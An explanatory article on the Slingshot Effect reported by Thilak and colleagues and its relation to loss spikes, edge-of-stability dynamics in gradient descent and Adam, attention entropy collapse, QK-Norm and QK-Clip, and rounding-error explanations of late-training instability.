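# Vimal Thilak's Slingshot Effect and its relation to loss spikes, the edge of stability and attention entropy collapse

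## What is the Slingshot Effect that Thilak and colleagues reported?

The Slingshot Effect is a repeating instability that appears late in the training of some neural networks, usually long after the network classifies all its training examples correctly. In each cycle, the weights of the network's last layer grow quickly, the training loss (a score for how wrong the network's answers are) jumps, and the weights then level off. Vimal Thilak, an engineer at Apple Machine Learning Research, and five colleagues described the effect in 2022. It drew interest mostly because, in their experiments, networks that had memorized their training data started to answer new questions correctly at about the time the cycles began.

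Thilak, Littwin and colleagues presented the finding in two versions. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) was a preprint and a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. *The Slingshot Effect* (2024) appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with a slightly more cautious abstract. Delayed generalization happens "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots in the 2022 abstract, which the 2024 abstract changes to "predominantly". The earlier version also describes the optimizer's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, as "surprising and useful", while the later one keeps only "surprising". According to both versions, the delayed generalization does not occur without slingshots.

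### Gradient descent, Adam and grokking

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The basic method is gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and subtracts μ times the gradient from the weights to reduce the loss, where μ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. A common variant adds momentum by stepping along a running average of recent gradients.

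The last layer of a classifier takes a vector of numbers, the features, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights to produce a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to 1, so that they can serve as probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In exact arithmetic this loss never reaches zero. Once the network ranks the correct class first on every training example, doubling all the last layer's weights makes it more confident and lowers the loss again, so training tends to keep increasing the weights.

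Under plain gradient descent that growth is slow. If the loss behaves like e^(−w) for a single weight w, its downhill slope is also e^(−w), and a weight that grows at the rate e^(−w) reaches about log t after t steps. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved a logarithmic rate of this kind in 2018 for linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate. (The 2022 slingshot paper gives their rate as linear in one place and logarithmic in another. The logarithmic one is right.)

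Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, changes this picture. It is an adaptive optimizer, meaning that it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. For a weight with gradient g, it keeps two running averages and combines them:

```
m = β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
v = β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
new weight = old weight − μ·m / (√v + ε)
```

Adam also rescales m and v by correction factors that matter only in the first steps. The quantity v is the second moment, and β2 sets how many recent steps it effectively averages over, roughly 50 at β2 = 0.98. Because Adam divides by √v, a weight whose gradient has held steady at one millionth moves about as far per step as one whose gradient has held steady at 1. Adam therefore largely avoids the slowdown that produces logarithmic growth under gradient descent.

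The constant ε, by default 10^-8, prevents division by zero and caps the multiplier on the averaged gradient at μ/ε. For most of training, √v is far larger than ε, so ε hardly affects the update. Very late in training, when the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, ε can determine how far the weights move.

The largest safe step size depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. Suppose the loss is a parabola, ½ax², where a is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate μ turns x into (1 − μa)x. If a is below 2/μ, x shrinks toward the minimum at zero. Above that value, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

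Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and AdamW is a version of Adam that applies this shrinkage separately from the gradient. Grokking is a sudden rise in validation accuracy (accuracy on examples held back from training) long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Alethea Power and four colleagues reported it in 2021 in small networks that learned arithmetic tables, and Thilak's group started from their set-up.

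### The cycle in the modular division experiment

The main task is division modulo the prime 97. The network is given two symbols, a and b, and must predict the symbol c for which a ÷ b = c. Nothing in the input identifies the symbols as numbers. The network can fit the training equations by memorizing them, but this doesn't help on the validation set, where it needs the structure that connects the equations.

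Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with width 128, four attention heads and about 450,000 parameters. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.98, ε = 10^-8 and batches of 512 equations. They set weight decay to zero, so nothing in the set-up explicitly kept the weights small.

Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy did not start to improve until after step 100,000. Meanwhile, validation loss fell at first, then rose as the network presumably grew more confident in its wrong answers, and finally dropped quickly to zero.

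During that long wait the researchers tracked the norm of the last layer's weights, which is the length of the weights taken as one long vector. They also measured how much the features coming out of each Transformer layer changed from one step to the next, relative to their size. The two measurements show a cycle:

1. After the network has fitted the training data, the last layer's norm grows rapidly. Training loss stays low and the features hardly change.
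2. The network suddenly gets some training examples wrong again, and the training loss spikes.
3. The norm stops growing and stays on a plateau. The features change quickly, and the training loss fluctuates until the network settles and the norm starts to grow again.

One full pass through this sequence is one Slingshot Effect, and a single run usually contains several. Validation accuracy typically jumped when the norm went from growth to plateau, and the features changed substantially only around the instability at this transition. The timing is suggestive because, while the norm grows, the network mostly becomes more confident in decisions it has already made. That doesn't help a network that has only memorized its data solve new equations, for which it needs different features.

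The earlier theory of late training does not account for this. Soudry's result and its extensions, including one to RMSProp and to Adam without momentum, describe a classifier whose direction moves smoothly toward the boundary with the widest margin between classes. They explain why the norm would grow and why long training could help, but they don't predict spikes or plateaus.

### Where the effect appeared and where it did not

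A two-layer Transformer trained on a table of 97 symbols is a narrow basis for a claim about optimizers, and Thilak and colleagues spent much of their 2022 paper trying to reproduce the cycle in other settings. They found slingshots and generalization on all 18 further arithmetic datasets they tried, which varied the operation and the share of equations used for training. For images, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They mostly trained on tiny subsets so that each network would fit its data quickly, leaving plenty of time for cycles.

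| Network | Training data | Optimizer | Slingshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, 12 layers | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | Yes, five clear cycles |
| VGG-style convolutional network, with and without batch normalization | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | Yes |
| Fully connected network, 6 layers | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | Yes |
| Deep linear network, 6 layers | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW, RMSProp | Yes |
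| Deep linear network, 6 layers | 200 CIFAR-10 images | Gradient descent with momentum | No |
| Transformer, 2 layers | Modular division | SGD with momentum | No |

The effect does not need nonlinear layers or attention, since it also appeared in a deep linear network, which is a chain of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear function in between. The runs on 200 images used all the images at every step, so random variation between batches cannot be the cause. Batch normalization, a standard technique for keeping the signals inside a network at a stable scale, did not prevent the cycles.

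In one case, the data did affect whether Slingshots appeared. Thilak and colleagues built an artificial dataset with eight classes centered at the corners of a three-dimensional cube. Slingshots appeared when they embedded the data in 128 dimensions, but not when the data stayed low-dimensional. They do not explain the difference in the paper.

The comparison of optimizers is more telling. SGD with momentum got a generous trial on modular division: three learning rates (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and 1.5 million steps, three times as many as the Adam runs. It produced no slingshots, and the network did not generalize. Adagrad, an older adaptive method, produced no slingshots either. RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient, did. (AdamW adds less to this list than it seems to. Most of the AdamW runs had weight decay at zero, which makes it identical to Adam.)

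The absence of the Slingshot Effect with Adagrad is a clue to its cause. Like Adam, Adagrad divides the gradient by the square root of past squared gradients, but it sums them all, so its denominator can only grow. In Adam and RMSProp, the denominator shrinks again when gradients become small, so the steps stay large. The title of the journal version of *The Slingshot Effect* refers to "Adaptive Gradient Methods", while Apple's research site lists it with "Adam-Family of Optimization Methods". Apple's narrower wording fits the evidence better, because Adagrad is also an adaptive gradient method.

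In *the slingshot helps with learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wu reproduced only part of this range. Wu trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the parity of three bits hidden among 40. Slingshots appeared with AdamW at its default weight decay, but not with plain Adam or with weight decay set to zero, which is the condition of the main Apple experiments. One small task cannot overturn results from many datasets and several architectures, but it shows that a small denominator and a long run are not always enough to produce slingshots.

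### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues proposed that the norm grows until the loss surface becomes too sharply curved for the optimizer's steps, and the weights then jump to another region. They analyzed a simplified optimizer on a quadratic loss to show why Adam might be especially prone to this. This optimizer has no running averages and divides each gradient by its absolute value plus ε.

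The argument is easiest to follow with a single weight. Take the parabola ½ax² again, with gradient g = ax. The simplified step is

```
new x = x − μ·g / (|g| + ε)
      = (1 − μa / (a|x| + ε)) · x
```

The distance to the minimum shrinks as long as the factor in front of x lies between −1 and 1, which requires μa / (a|x| + ε) to stay below 2. This is hardest to satisfy close to the minimum. There a|x| vanishes, only ε remains in the denominator, and the condition becomes

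```
a < 2ε/μ
```

With many weights the same bound applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and it guarantees convergence from any starting point.

The bound is very strict. With μ = 0.001, plain gradient descent is stable at curvatures up to 2,000, while the limit for the simplified adaptive optimizer is 2×10^-5 at the default ε of 10^-8 and 2×10^-2 at ε = 10^-5. The limit is so low because, once gradients fall far below ε, the adaptive rule is the same as gradient descent with a learning rate of μ/ε, which is 100,000 at the default settings.

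The parabola doesn't explain the whole cycle, though. If the curvature exceeds the limit, the weight bounces between two points on either side of the minimum instead of diverging. Each point is μ/2 − ε/a from the minimum, which is less than 0.0005 at this learning rate. The parabola therefore explains why the weights cannot settle in a curved valley, but not why the norm grows beforehand. A visible loss spike would also need something else, such as many weights overshooting together on a surface that is not a parabola.

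The simplification itself is less of a problem than it may look. Setting β1 = β2 = 0 in Adam switches off both running averages and leaves exactly the rule in the derivation. On the artificial eight-class data the researchers still saw slingshots at that setting, so Adam's memory does not seem to be necessary there. (Wu could not reproduce this result either.)

Their direct evidence on curvature comes from the four basic arithmetic tasks, where they measured the curvature of the loss along Adam's latest update. On all four tasks, it peaked briefly when the norm passed from growth to plateau, then settled back down. This is weak support for the hypothesis. The paper does not compare the height of the peaks with 2ε/μ, so the measurement does not establish that the network crossed the predicted limit. There is also reason to expect a peak whatever caused the spike, because cross-entropy loss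 is nearly flat where the network is confident and correct, and regains its curvature as soon as the network starts to get examples wrong.

### Varying ε

The bound implies that training with a larger ε stays stable at higher curvature, so raising ε far enough should eliminate slingshots. On modular division, the cycles became fewer and grokking came later as ε rose from 10^-8. At 10^-5 there were no slingshots, and the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 updates. Every run that grokked also had slingshots. Runs on other arithmetic tasks generally also had slingshots at low values of ε and none at high ones.

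The group also measured the cosine distance between the weights and their starting values, which measures changes in direction but not length. The weights below the last layer turned well away from their initial direction in runs with slingshots (ε of 10^-8 and 10^-7), but stayed close to it at ε of 10^-5 and 10^-4.

The ε sweep is the strongest experiment in the paper because it changes only one setting. It shows that, on these tasks, the effect depends on how small Adam's denominator can get. It is weaker evidence that curvature causes the effect, because when gradients are much smaller than ε, raising ε from 10^-8 to 10^-5 also makes each step up to a thousand times shorter. A network whose weights barely change will avoid instabilities whatever their cause and stay near its starting direction, and it may well need more than 500,000 updates to generalize. A later explanation, that numerical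 rounding error makes the norm grow, must also account for the sweep's results.

A cutoff of 10^-5 does not hold in general either. On the artificial eight-class data, the best validation accuracy came at ε = 10^-5, in a run that had slingshots. This is consistent with a bound of 2ε/μ if the loss is more sharply curved on that problem, but then nobody can predict the cutoff for a new task without first measuring its curvature.

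Thilak and colleagues wrote that "we lack a satisfactory theoretical explanation" and that they had therefore removed all attempts at a rigorous mathematical definition. They also left open what makes the norm stop growing. They distinguished the effect from two instabilities that other researchers had already described. One is the catapult mechanism, a single early jump in the loss when SGD starts with a large learning rate. The other is the edge of stability, which at the time was known from full-batch gradient descent. The second contrast soon weakened, because *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) extended the regime to adaptive optimizers and found in experiments that these can move into sharply curved regions by adjusting their own denominators.

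## What causes loss spikes, edge-of-stability oscillations and attention entropy collapse?

Gradient descent becomes unstable when its steps are too long for the curvature of the loss. Training can move into regions of higher curvature, which leads to edge-of-stability oscillations. The optimizer can also lengthen its steps, which is how Adam can produce loss spikes. The cause of attention entropy collapse is less certain. Researchers have observed it together with unstable training in Transformers, but have not established which causes the other.

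### The edge of stability in gradient descent

Most papers on this subject write the learning rate as η instead of μ. In that notation, each step of gradient descent on the parabola ½ax² multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa, so the weight diverges if the curvature a exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this limit with a curvature of 20. At η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, and the weight swings back and forth across the minimum before settling there. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps the weight is 38 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

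With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so stability requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks with gradient descent on the full dataset and found that the sharpness did not stay below this limit for long. It kept rising, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to avoid any instability, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. They do not know why the sharpness rises.

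In one small network trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose to its limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, a little farther at each step. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. Training continued without diverging. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run made the sharpness rise again at once, until it stopped at the new limit of 300.

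On a parabola, the swings would grow forever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why they stop growing in a network. Picture the weights swinging across a valley with sharpness S, at a distance x from the bottom. The swing adds about ½Sx² to the loss, and gradient descent can reduce this amount by moving along the valley to a place where S is smaller. Although x changes sign at every step, x² does not, so the push always points toward flatter ground. It comes from the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which a parabola lacks. Writing y for the sharpness minus 2/η, Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two approximate equations:

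```
new x = −(1 + η·y)·x
new y = y + η·(r − k·x²/2)
```

Here r is the strength of progressive sharpening, and k measures how steeply the sharpness varies from place to place. While x is small, y rises steadily. Once y is positive, the swings grow exponentially, by 10% per step at η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 210. When the size of x exceeds √(2r/k), the bracket in the second equation turns negative and the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again. Ecologists use equations of the same form to model predator and prey populations.

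This analysis assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable at a time. Under cross-entropy loss, however, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness typically drops at the end of training, because the loss is nearly flat once the network classifies its examples by a wide margin. Slingshots also appear in this late phase.

### The limit for Adam

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* derives a limit for Adam by freezing the second moment v for a short stretch of training. Each weight then simply has its own fixed learning rate, and stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's denominator has rescaled each coordinate. The limit is

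```
(2 + 2·β1) / ((1 − β1)·η) = 38/η   at β1 = 0.9
```

Adam's stability threshold at β1 = 0.9 is 19 times as high as 2/η because Adam uses a running average of the gradient. When the weights oscillate, successive gradients have opposite signs and largely cancel in the average. If the gradient alternates between g and −g, the average also alternates in sign, with size g·(1 − β1)/(1 + β1), which is g/19 at β1 = 0.9.

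*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* found that when several image networks were trained with full-batch Adam, the preconditioned sharpness rose to about 38/η and stayed there, although this limit was not guaranteed to apply to real Adam, which keeps updating v. Other adaptive optimizers behaved the same way at their own limits, including Adagrad, which produced no slingshots in Apple's experiments. With small batches the preconditioned sharpness tended to stay lower, so in ordinary training 38/η is closer to an upper limit than to the value where the sharpness settles.

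Adam can also regain stability while the loss surface stays just as curved, which plain gradient descent cannot do. Larger swings produce larger gradients, which raise v and shorten the steps. In the experiments, the instability ended this way at small learning rates, while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. At a larger learning rate, the weights instead moved to a flatter region.

Fong and Yang (2026) analyze this feedback in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*. When Adam's steps are too long for stability, the gradients grow, which raises v and shortens the steps. When the steps are short enough, the gradients shrink, so v decays and the steps lengthen. Adam therefore approaches the stability limit from both sides, even on a quadratic loss, whose curvature never changes.

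They also found that the feedback holds the preconditioned curvature along the gradient, rescaled in the same way, near the limit. They call this the active curvature. The feedback does not directly control the largest curvature. For example, on a simple loss where each weight has its own separate parabola, a weight with almost no gradient has a decaying v, so its preconditioned curvature can climb far above the limit. This does little harm as long as the weight stays close to its minimum and barely moves.

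The table gives some of their full-batch results, on a scale where the stability limit is always 2.

| Network | β1 | Learning rate | Largest preconditioned curvature | Active curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 0.001 | 3.35 | 2.02 |
| Fully connected | 0.9 | 0.001 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected | 0.9 | 0.01 | 5.07 | 1.97 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 0 | 0.0003 | 2.89 | 2.02 |
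| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.9 | 0.0003 | 1.95 | 1.47 |

At the usual β1 of 0.9 and a moderate learning rate, the two measures mostly agree, so the earlier description based on preconditioned sharpness still holds. The distinction matters more without momentum or at a high learning rate. The LSTM is an exception because its active curvature stayed well below 2.

Fong and Yang also predicted that consecutive gradients near the limit would point in almost opposite directions, and observed this for long stretches in networks up to GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters. The loss could still fall smoothly during these stretches. It was smoother and typically lower when measured halfway between consecutive positions of the weights, as expected if the weights were bouncing around a slowly moving center. Their proofs cover some quadratic losses with momentum and more general losses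 without it. Extending the proofs to small-batch noise remains an open problem.

### Why Adam's loss can spike

The feedback through v is slow to react. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, argue that this delay can turn a small oscillation into a loss spike. They describe five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. As the gradients shrink, v decays. Adam's effective step size, η/√v, grows, and the preconditioned sharpness rises with it.
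3. The preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit. The weights overshoot and the gradients grow, but v continues to decay.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which shortens the steps.
5. The preconditioned sharpness drops below the limit and the loss comes down again.

The third stage occurs because v is a running average of the squared gradient, so it falls whenever the current squared gradient is below it. By the end of a long, smooth descent, the gradient is far smaller than √v, because v still includes the larger gradients of earlier steps. When the instability begins, v therefore keeps falling until the gradient has grown back to √v.

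The simplest example is the parabola ½θ², with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so changes in the loss surface cannot cause the spike. Adam's effective step size crosses the limit of 38 at epoch 782 (each epoch is one step), but v keeps decaying until epoch 845. At β2 = 0.99, √v shrinks by a factor of about 0.995 per step. After those 63 steps it has fallen to 73% of its value at the crossing, so the effective step size has grown by 37%, to about 52. The steps are too long throughout this period, and the swings keep growing.

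With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, √v stayed close to the size of the gradient and rose as soon as the gradient did, which produced a small, persistent oscillation around the limit. This comparison changes both settings at once, so it doesn't cleanly separate their effects. But β1 mainly moves the limit (to 8/η at 0.6), while β2 determines how long v takes to respond to changes in the gradient.

Bai and colleagues proved that the five stages occur on this parabola when Adam runs without momentum. They also proved that some common schedules for reducing the learning rate cannot prevent the instability if β2 is close enough to 1.

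The parabola shows that Adam's memory is enough to produce a spike, but in real networks the curvature changes too, and the evidence that memory is responsible there comes from experiments. In a two-layer network, the ordinary sharpness leveled off early while the preconditioned sharpness kept climbing because v was shrinking. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit at epoch 179, the loss spiked at epoch 184, and by epoch 206 the loss was falling again. Raising ε to 0.1 at the start of the spike eliminated the instability, as their account predicts, but a larger ε also shortens the steps, as in Apple's experiments. Lowering β2 is a more specific test, and it made spikes rarer in their Transformers. They still expect the loss surface and Adam's denominator to act together in large models, and they could not separate the two effects.

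A long memory in v, the running average of squared gradients, doesn't always lead to spikes. Most of Fong and Yang's runs used β2 = 0.999, and many of them hovered near the stability limit for thousands of steps. Whether a run spikes may depend on how far the gradient has fallen below √v when training reaches the limit. In Bai and colleagues' two-layer network, the gradient was much smaller than √v just before the spike.

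### Attention entropy collapse

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) studied an instability specific to attention layers. The paper also comes from Apple, and three of its authors (Shuangfei Zhai, Etai Littwin and Josh Susskind) worked on the slingshot papers. Thilak is not an author.

In an attention layer, every token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) has a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is an attention logit. For each token, a softmax turns its row of logits into weights A₁, A₂ and so on, which add up to 1 and determine how much the token draws on each position. The attention entropy of the row is

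```
entropy = −(A₁·log A₁ + A₂·log A₂ + … )
```

When attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens, its entropy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one position. Entropy collapse means that the average entropy falls close to zero.

Zhai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the entropy. Let T be the number of tokens, and let σ be the spectral norm of the combined query and key weights (the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector), multiplied by a similar measure of the size of the inputs. Then

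```
q = exp(−σ·√(T/(T−1)))
entropy ≥ log(1 + (T−1)·q) + σ·√(T·(T−1))·q / (1 + (T−1)·q)
```

For 100 tokens, the lower bound on attention entropy is about 2.5 nats at σ = 5, 0.05 at σ = 10 and 0.0005 at σ = 15. Tripling σ from 5 to 15 therefore takes a layer from guaranteed broad attention to possible collapse. Some inputs and weights reach the bound, so the entropy can collapse when the weights are large, but it doesn't have to.

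To test whether entropy collapse destabilizes training, Zhai and colleagues induced it in a Vision Transformer learning to classify ImageNet photographs. They divided all attention logits by a temperature, normally 1, and suddenly cut it to 0.1, which made every logit ten times as large. When they cut it at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, entropy in the first attention layer fell to nearly zero, the sharpness rose above 38/η and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the same cut reduced the entropy less. The sharpness stayed below 38/η and the network recovered, but it ended up less accurate than a network trained without the cut. Raising the temperature to 100 at epoch 10 hurt accuracy but did not destabilize training, so a sudden change in temperature does not by itself explain the instability.

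The experiment makes a causal link plausible, but it has two weaknesses. Larger logits are also more sensitive to small changes in the query and key weights, which can raise the curvature whether or not the entropy matters. And Zhai and colleagues describe measuring the ordinary sharpness, whereas 38/η is the limit for preconditioned sharpness, so crossing it does not show exactly when Adam becomes unstable. They write that it is unclear whether collapse causes instability.

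Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W by

```
γ · W / (spectral norm of W)
```

where γ is a single learned number that starts at 1. Adam tends to change every entry of a matrix by a similar amount, and in a matrix of width w these changes can add up to a change in the spectral norm of order √w or more. With σReparam, γ alone sets the spectral norm, so the norm changes at a rate that does not depend on the size of the matrix. The network can still represent the same functions as before. Fixing the spectral norm without a learned γ also gave stable training, but accuracy on ImageNet was only 69.8%.

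In their main robustness test, Zhai and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and warmup in a well-tuned recipe for a Vision Transformer, for eight combinations in all. Every combination except the original settings diverged. With σReparam all eight converged, at an average accuracy of 81.4%, even without the normalization layers that usually stabilize such networks. In machine translation, two of three runs of a very deep model (100 encoder and 100 decoder layers) diverged without σReparam and none diverged with it, but translation quality was somewhat lower than in the one baseline run that converged.

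These results show that σReparam makes training more stable. They are weaker evidence that entropy collapse causes instability, because σReparam also changes linear layers outside attention.

### How developers now control attention logits

Language models now commonly use methods that act directly on queries and keys. QK-Norm rescales both vectors to a standard length before taking their dot product. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so growing query and key weights can no longer inflate the logits. *SwiftQK* (2026) traces the use of QK-Norm to ViT-22B, a large Vision Transformer, and reports that recent series of open language models have adopted it.

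Most versions of QK-Norm multiply the rescaled vectors by learned factors called gains, which can also grow. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports this problem in a model that makes predictions from tables. Without QK-Norm, growing attention scales preceded abrupt jumps in the gradient and the training loss. With QK-Norm and learned gains, the loss stayed nearly constant, but the scales still grew and the gradient eventually rose. The released model has no learned gains.

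*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out that QK-Norm also discards most of the information in the length of a query or key. *QUEST* (2026) normalizes only the keys, so each token can still adjust how narrowly it attends through the length of its query.

QK-Clip shrinks an attention head's query and key weights only when its logits become too large, and leaves the attention formula unchanged. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, introduced it in 2025 for its language model Kimi K2. According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the K2 team identified sudden increases in the logits of certain attention heads as the main cause of its loss spikes. The problem arose with Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each matrix update, making it roughly equally large in all directions. QK-Clip checks each head's largest logit after every step. If it is 400 and the threshold is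 100, QK-Clip halves the head's query and key weights, which cuts its logits to a quarter. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a later language model, describes using QK-Clip for the same purpose.

In *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), clipping did not prevent instability at the highest learning rate tested, 0.03. *Musec* (2026) reports that Muon diverged at its highest learning rate with or without QK-Clip, while a method that limits the size of Muon's momentum still converged. Large attention logits are therefore probably not the only source of instability at high learning rates.

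Large logits are not always a problem. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released language model, and found more than 25 heads above K2's threshold of 100. Further training with AdamW or Muon changed the maximum logit by no more than 1%, and clipping was unnecessary. Continued growth in the logits seems to be a better warning sign than their size.

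## Is a slingshot caused by curvature, by Adam's memory or by rounding error?

High curvature and the slow reaction of Adam's second moment can both destabilize training, so either could cause slingshots. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) proposed that slingshots instead come from rounding error, which sets part of the gradient to zero once a network becomes very confident. Their experiments are strong evidence that rounding triggers the slingshots in the settings they tested. They don't rule out a role for Adam or for curvature, and some slingshots occur in settings where this rounding error cannot happen.

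### How the correct class's gradient disappears

Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient on a wrong class's logit is the probability the network gives that class. For the correct class, the gradient is the class's probability minus 1. If the correct class has probability 1 − δ, its gradient is −δ and the wrong classes' gradients add up to δ, so all the gradients sum to zero.

Rounding breaks this balance when δ is very small. Float32, the usual 32-bit number format, can store numbers as small as about 10^-38, but near 1 its values are about 10^-7 apart. The wrong classes' gradients are close to zero, so float32 stores them accurately. For the correct class, the software first computes the probability, which rounds to exactly 1, and then subtracts 1, leaving a gradient of exactly 0. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

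*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. Each wrong class has a gradient of e^(−18), or about 1.5×10^-8. The correct class should have a gradient of −3×10^-8, but standard software returns zero.

According to Liu and colleagues, collapse begins when the correct logit leads the next one by about 16 (23 ln 2). Barron and colleagues measure the lead over all the wrong classes combined and put the threshold at 16.6 (24 ln 2). Their figure is more exact because computers round to the nearest number they can represent, so adding an amount to 1 has no effect if it is no more than half the gap between 1 and the next such number. The threshold is about 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, and 36.7 in the 64-bit format float64.

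Prieto and colleagues suspected that slingshots might be a way for networks to avoid full collapse. They also noted that Neel Nanda and colleagues had explained slingshots with a very similar mechanism in 2023. Liu's group went further and described how collapse could produce the whole build-up to a spike.

### How rounding could make the norm grow

The last layer has one weight vector for each class. Each vector's gradient is the gradient on that class's logit multiplied by the feature vector. In exact arithmetic these gradients sum to zero across classes, so gradient descent never moves the average of the class vectors. After Softmax Collapse only the wrong classes' gradients remain, so the average starts to drift.

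Let W be the mean classifier weight, F the mean feature and K the number of classes. Liu and colleagues reduce the drift to two equations:

```
new W = W − (η·δ/K)·F
new F = F − η·δ·W
```

W and F push each other away until they point in opposite directions, and both grow by a factor of 1 + ηδ/√K per step. The researchers call this feedback loop Numerical Feature Inflation. In their experiments, the mean feature grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, then rapidly, and W and F became almost exactly opposed. Even the correct classes' logits became strongly negative. This doesn't hurt accuracy by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

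The formula also shows how much the loop depends on Adam. With 97 classes, as in modular division, and δ = 5×10^-8, plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 would need about 140 billion steps to double W and F. When gradients are far below ε, Adam's multiplier approaches η/ε, which is 100,000 at ε = 10^-8 and cuts the doubling time to about 1,400 steps. At ε = 10^-5, doubling would take 1.4 million steps, longer than the 500,000 updates in which Apple's network showed no slingshots at that setting. This rough calculation is not in the paper and holds δ fixed, but it suggests that the rounding error has little effect until Adam magnifies it.

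The equations make three strong assumptions: all examples of a class have nearly the same features, the features can move freely, and training uses plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so it can move the mean classifier weight even when the gradients do sum to zero.

### From a returning gradient to a loss spike

Examples near the boundary between classes have a larger δ, so their features drift faster. The examples of each class spread out, and some lose part of their lead. When an example's lead falls back below the threshold, its correct-class gradient suddenly reappears.

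Liu and colleagues estimate the resulting step with η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. The average gradient before the spike is about 3×10^-9, and the returning gradient is at least 2^-23, or 1.19×10^-7:

```
m    = 0.9 × 3×10^-9 + 0.1 × 1.19×10^-7                 = 1.46×10^-8
√v   = √(0.95 × (3×10^-9)² + 0.05 × (1.19×10^-7)²)      = 2.7×10^-8
step = 0.001 × m / (√v + 10^-8)                          = 4×10^-4
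```

(The paper prints ε inside the square root, which would give a step of only 1.5×10^-7. The stated result fits the standard formula, with ε outside.)

The measured steps at the spike match this estimate. Updates in the last layer averaged about 10^-5 before the spike and then formed two sharp clusters near ±4×10^-4, a more than 40-fold jump in size. The calculation doesn't explain the size of that jump, because with a steady gradient of 3×10^-9 the same formula gives steps of 2.3×10^-4 before the spike, over 20 times the measured average.

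Adam often takes steps larger than 4×10^-4 early in training. This step is disruptive because so many weights move by the same amount at once in a network that had almost stopped changing. The loss rises to the level of random guessing.

After the spike, the weight norms stay fairly stable while the features and logits shrink back. Liu's group hypothesizes that the large step may disrupt an alignment between the weights and the inputs that had amplified the features. This is only a hypothesis, so the plateau that Thilak and colleagues could not explain remains largely unexplained.

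### Does removing the rounding error remove the slingshots?

Liu and colleagues kept the weights in float32 but computed the loss in float64, and the spikes disappeared. This is strong evidence for rounding error because the network, the data and the optimizer stayed the same. The spikes persisted when they capped the gaps between logits at 100, which kept every gradient large enough for float32 to store. This points to rounding near 1 rather than underflow as the cause.

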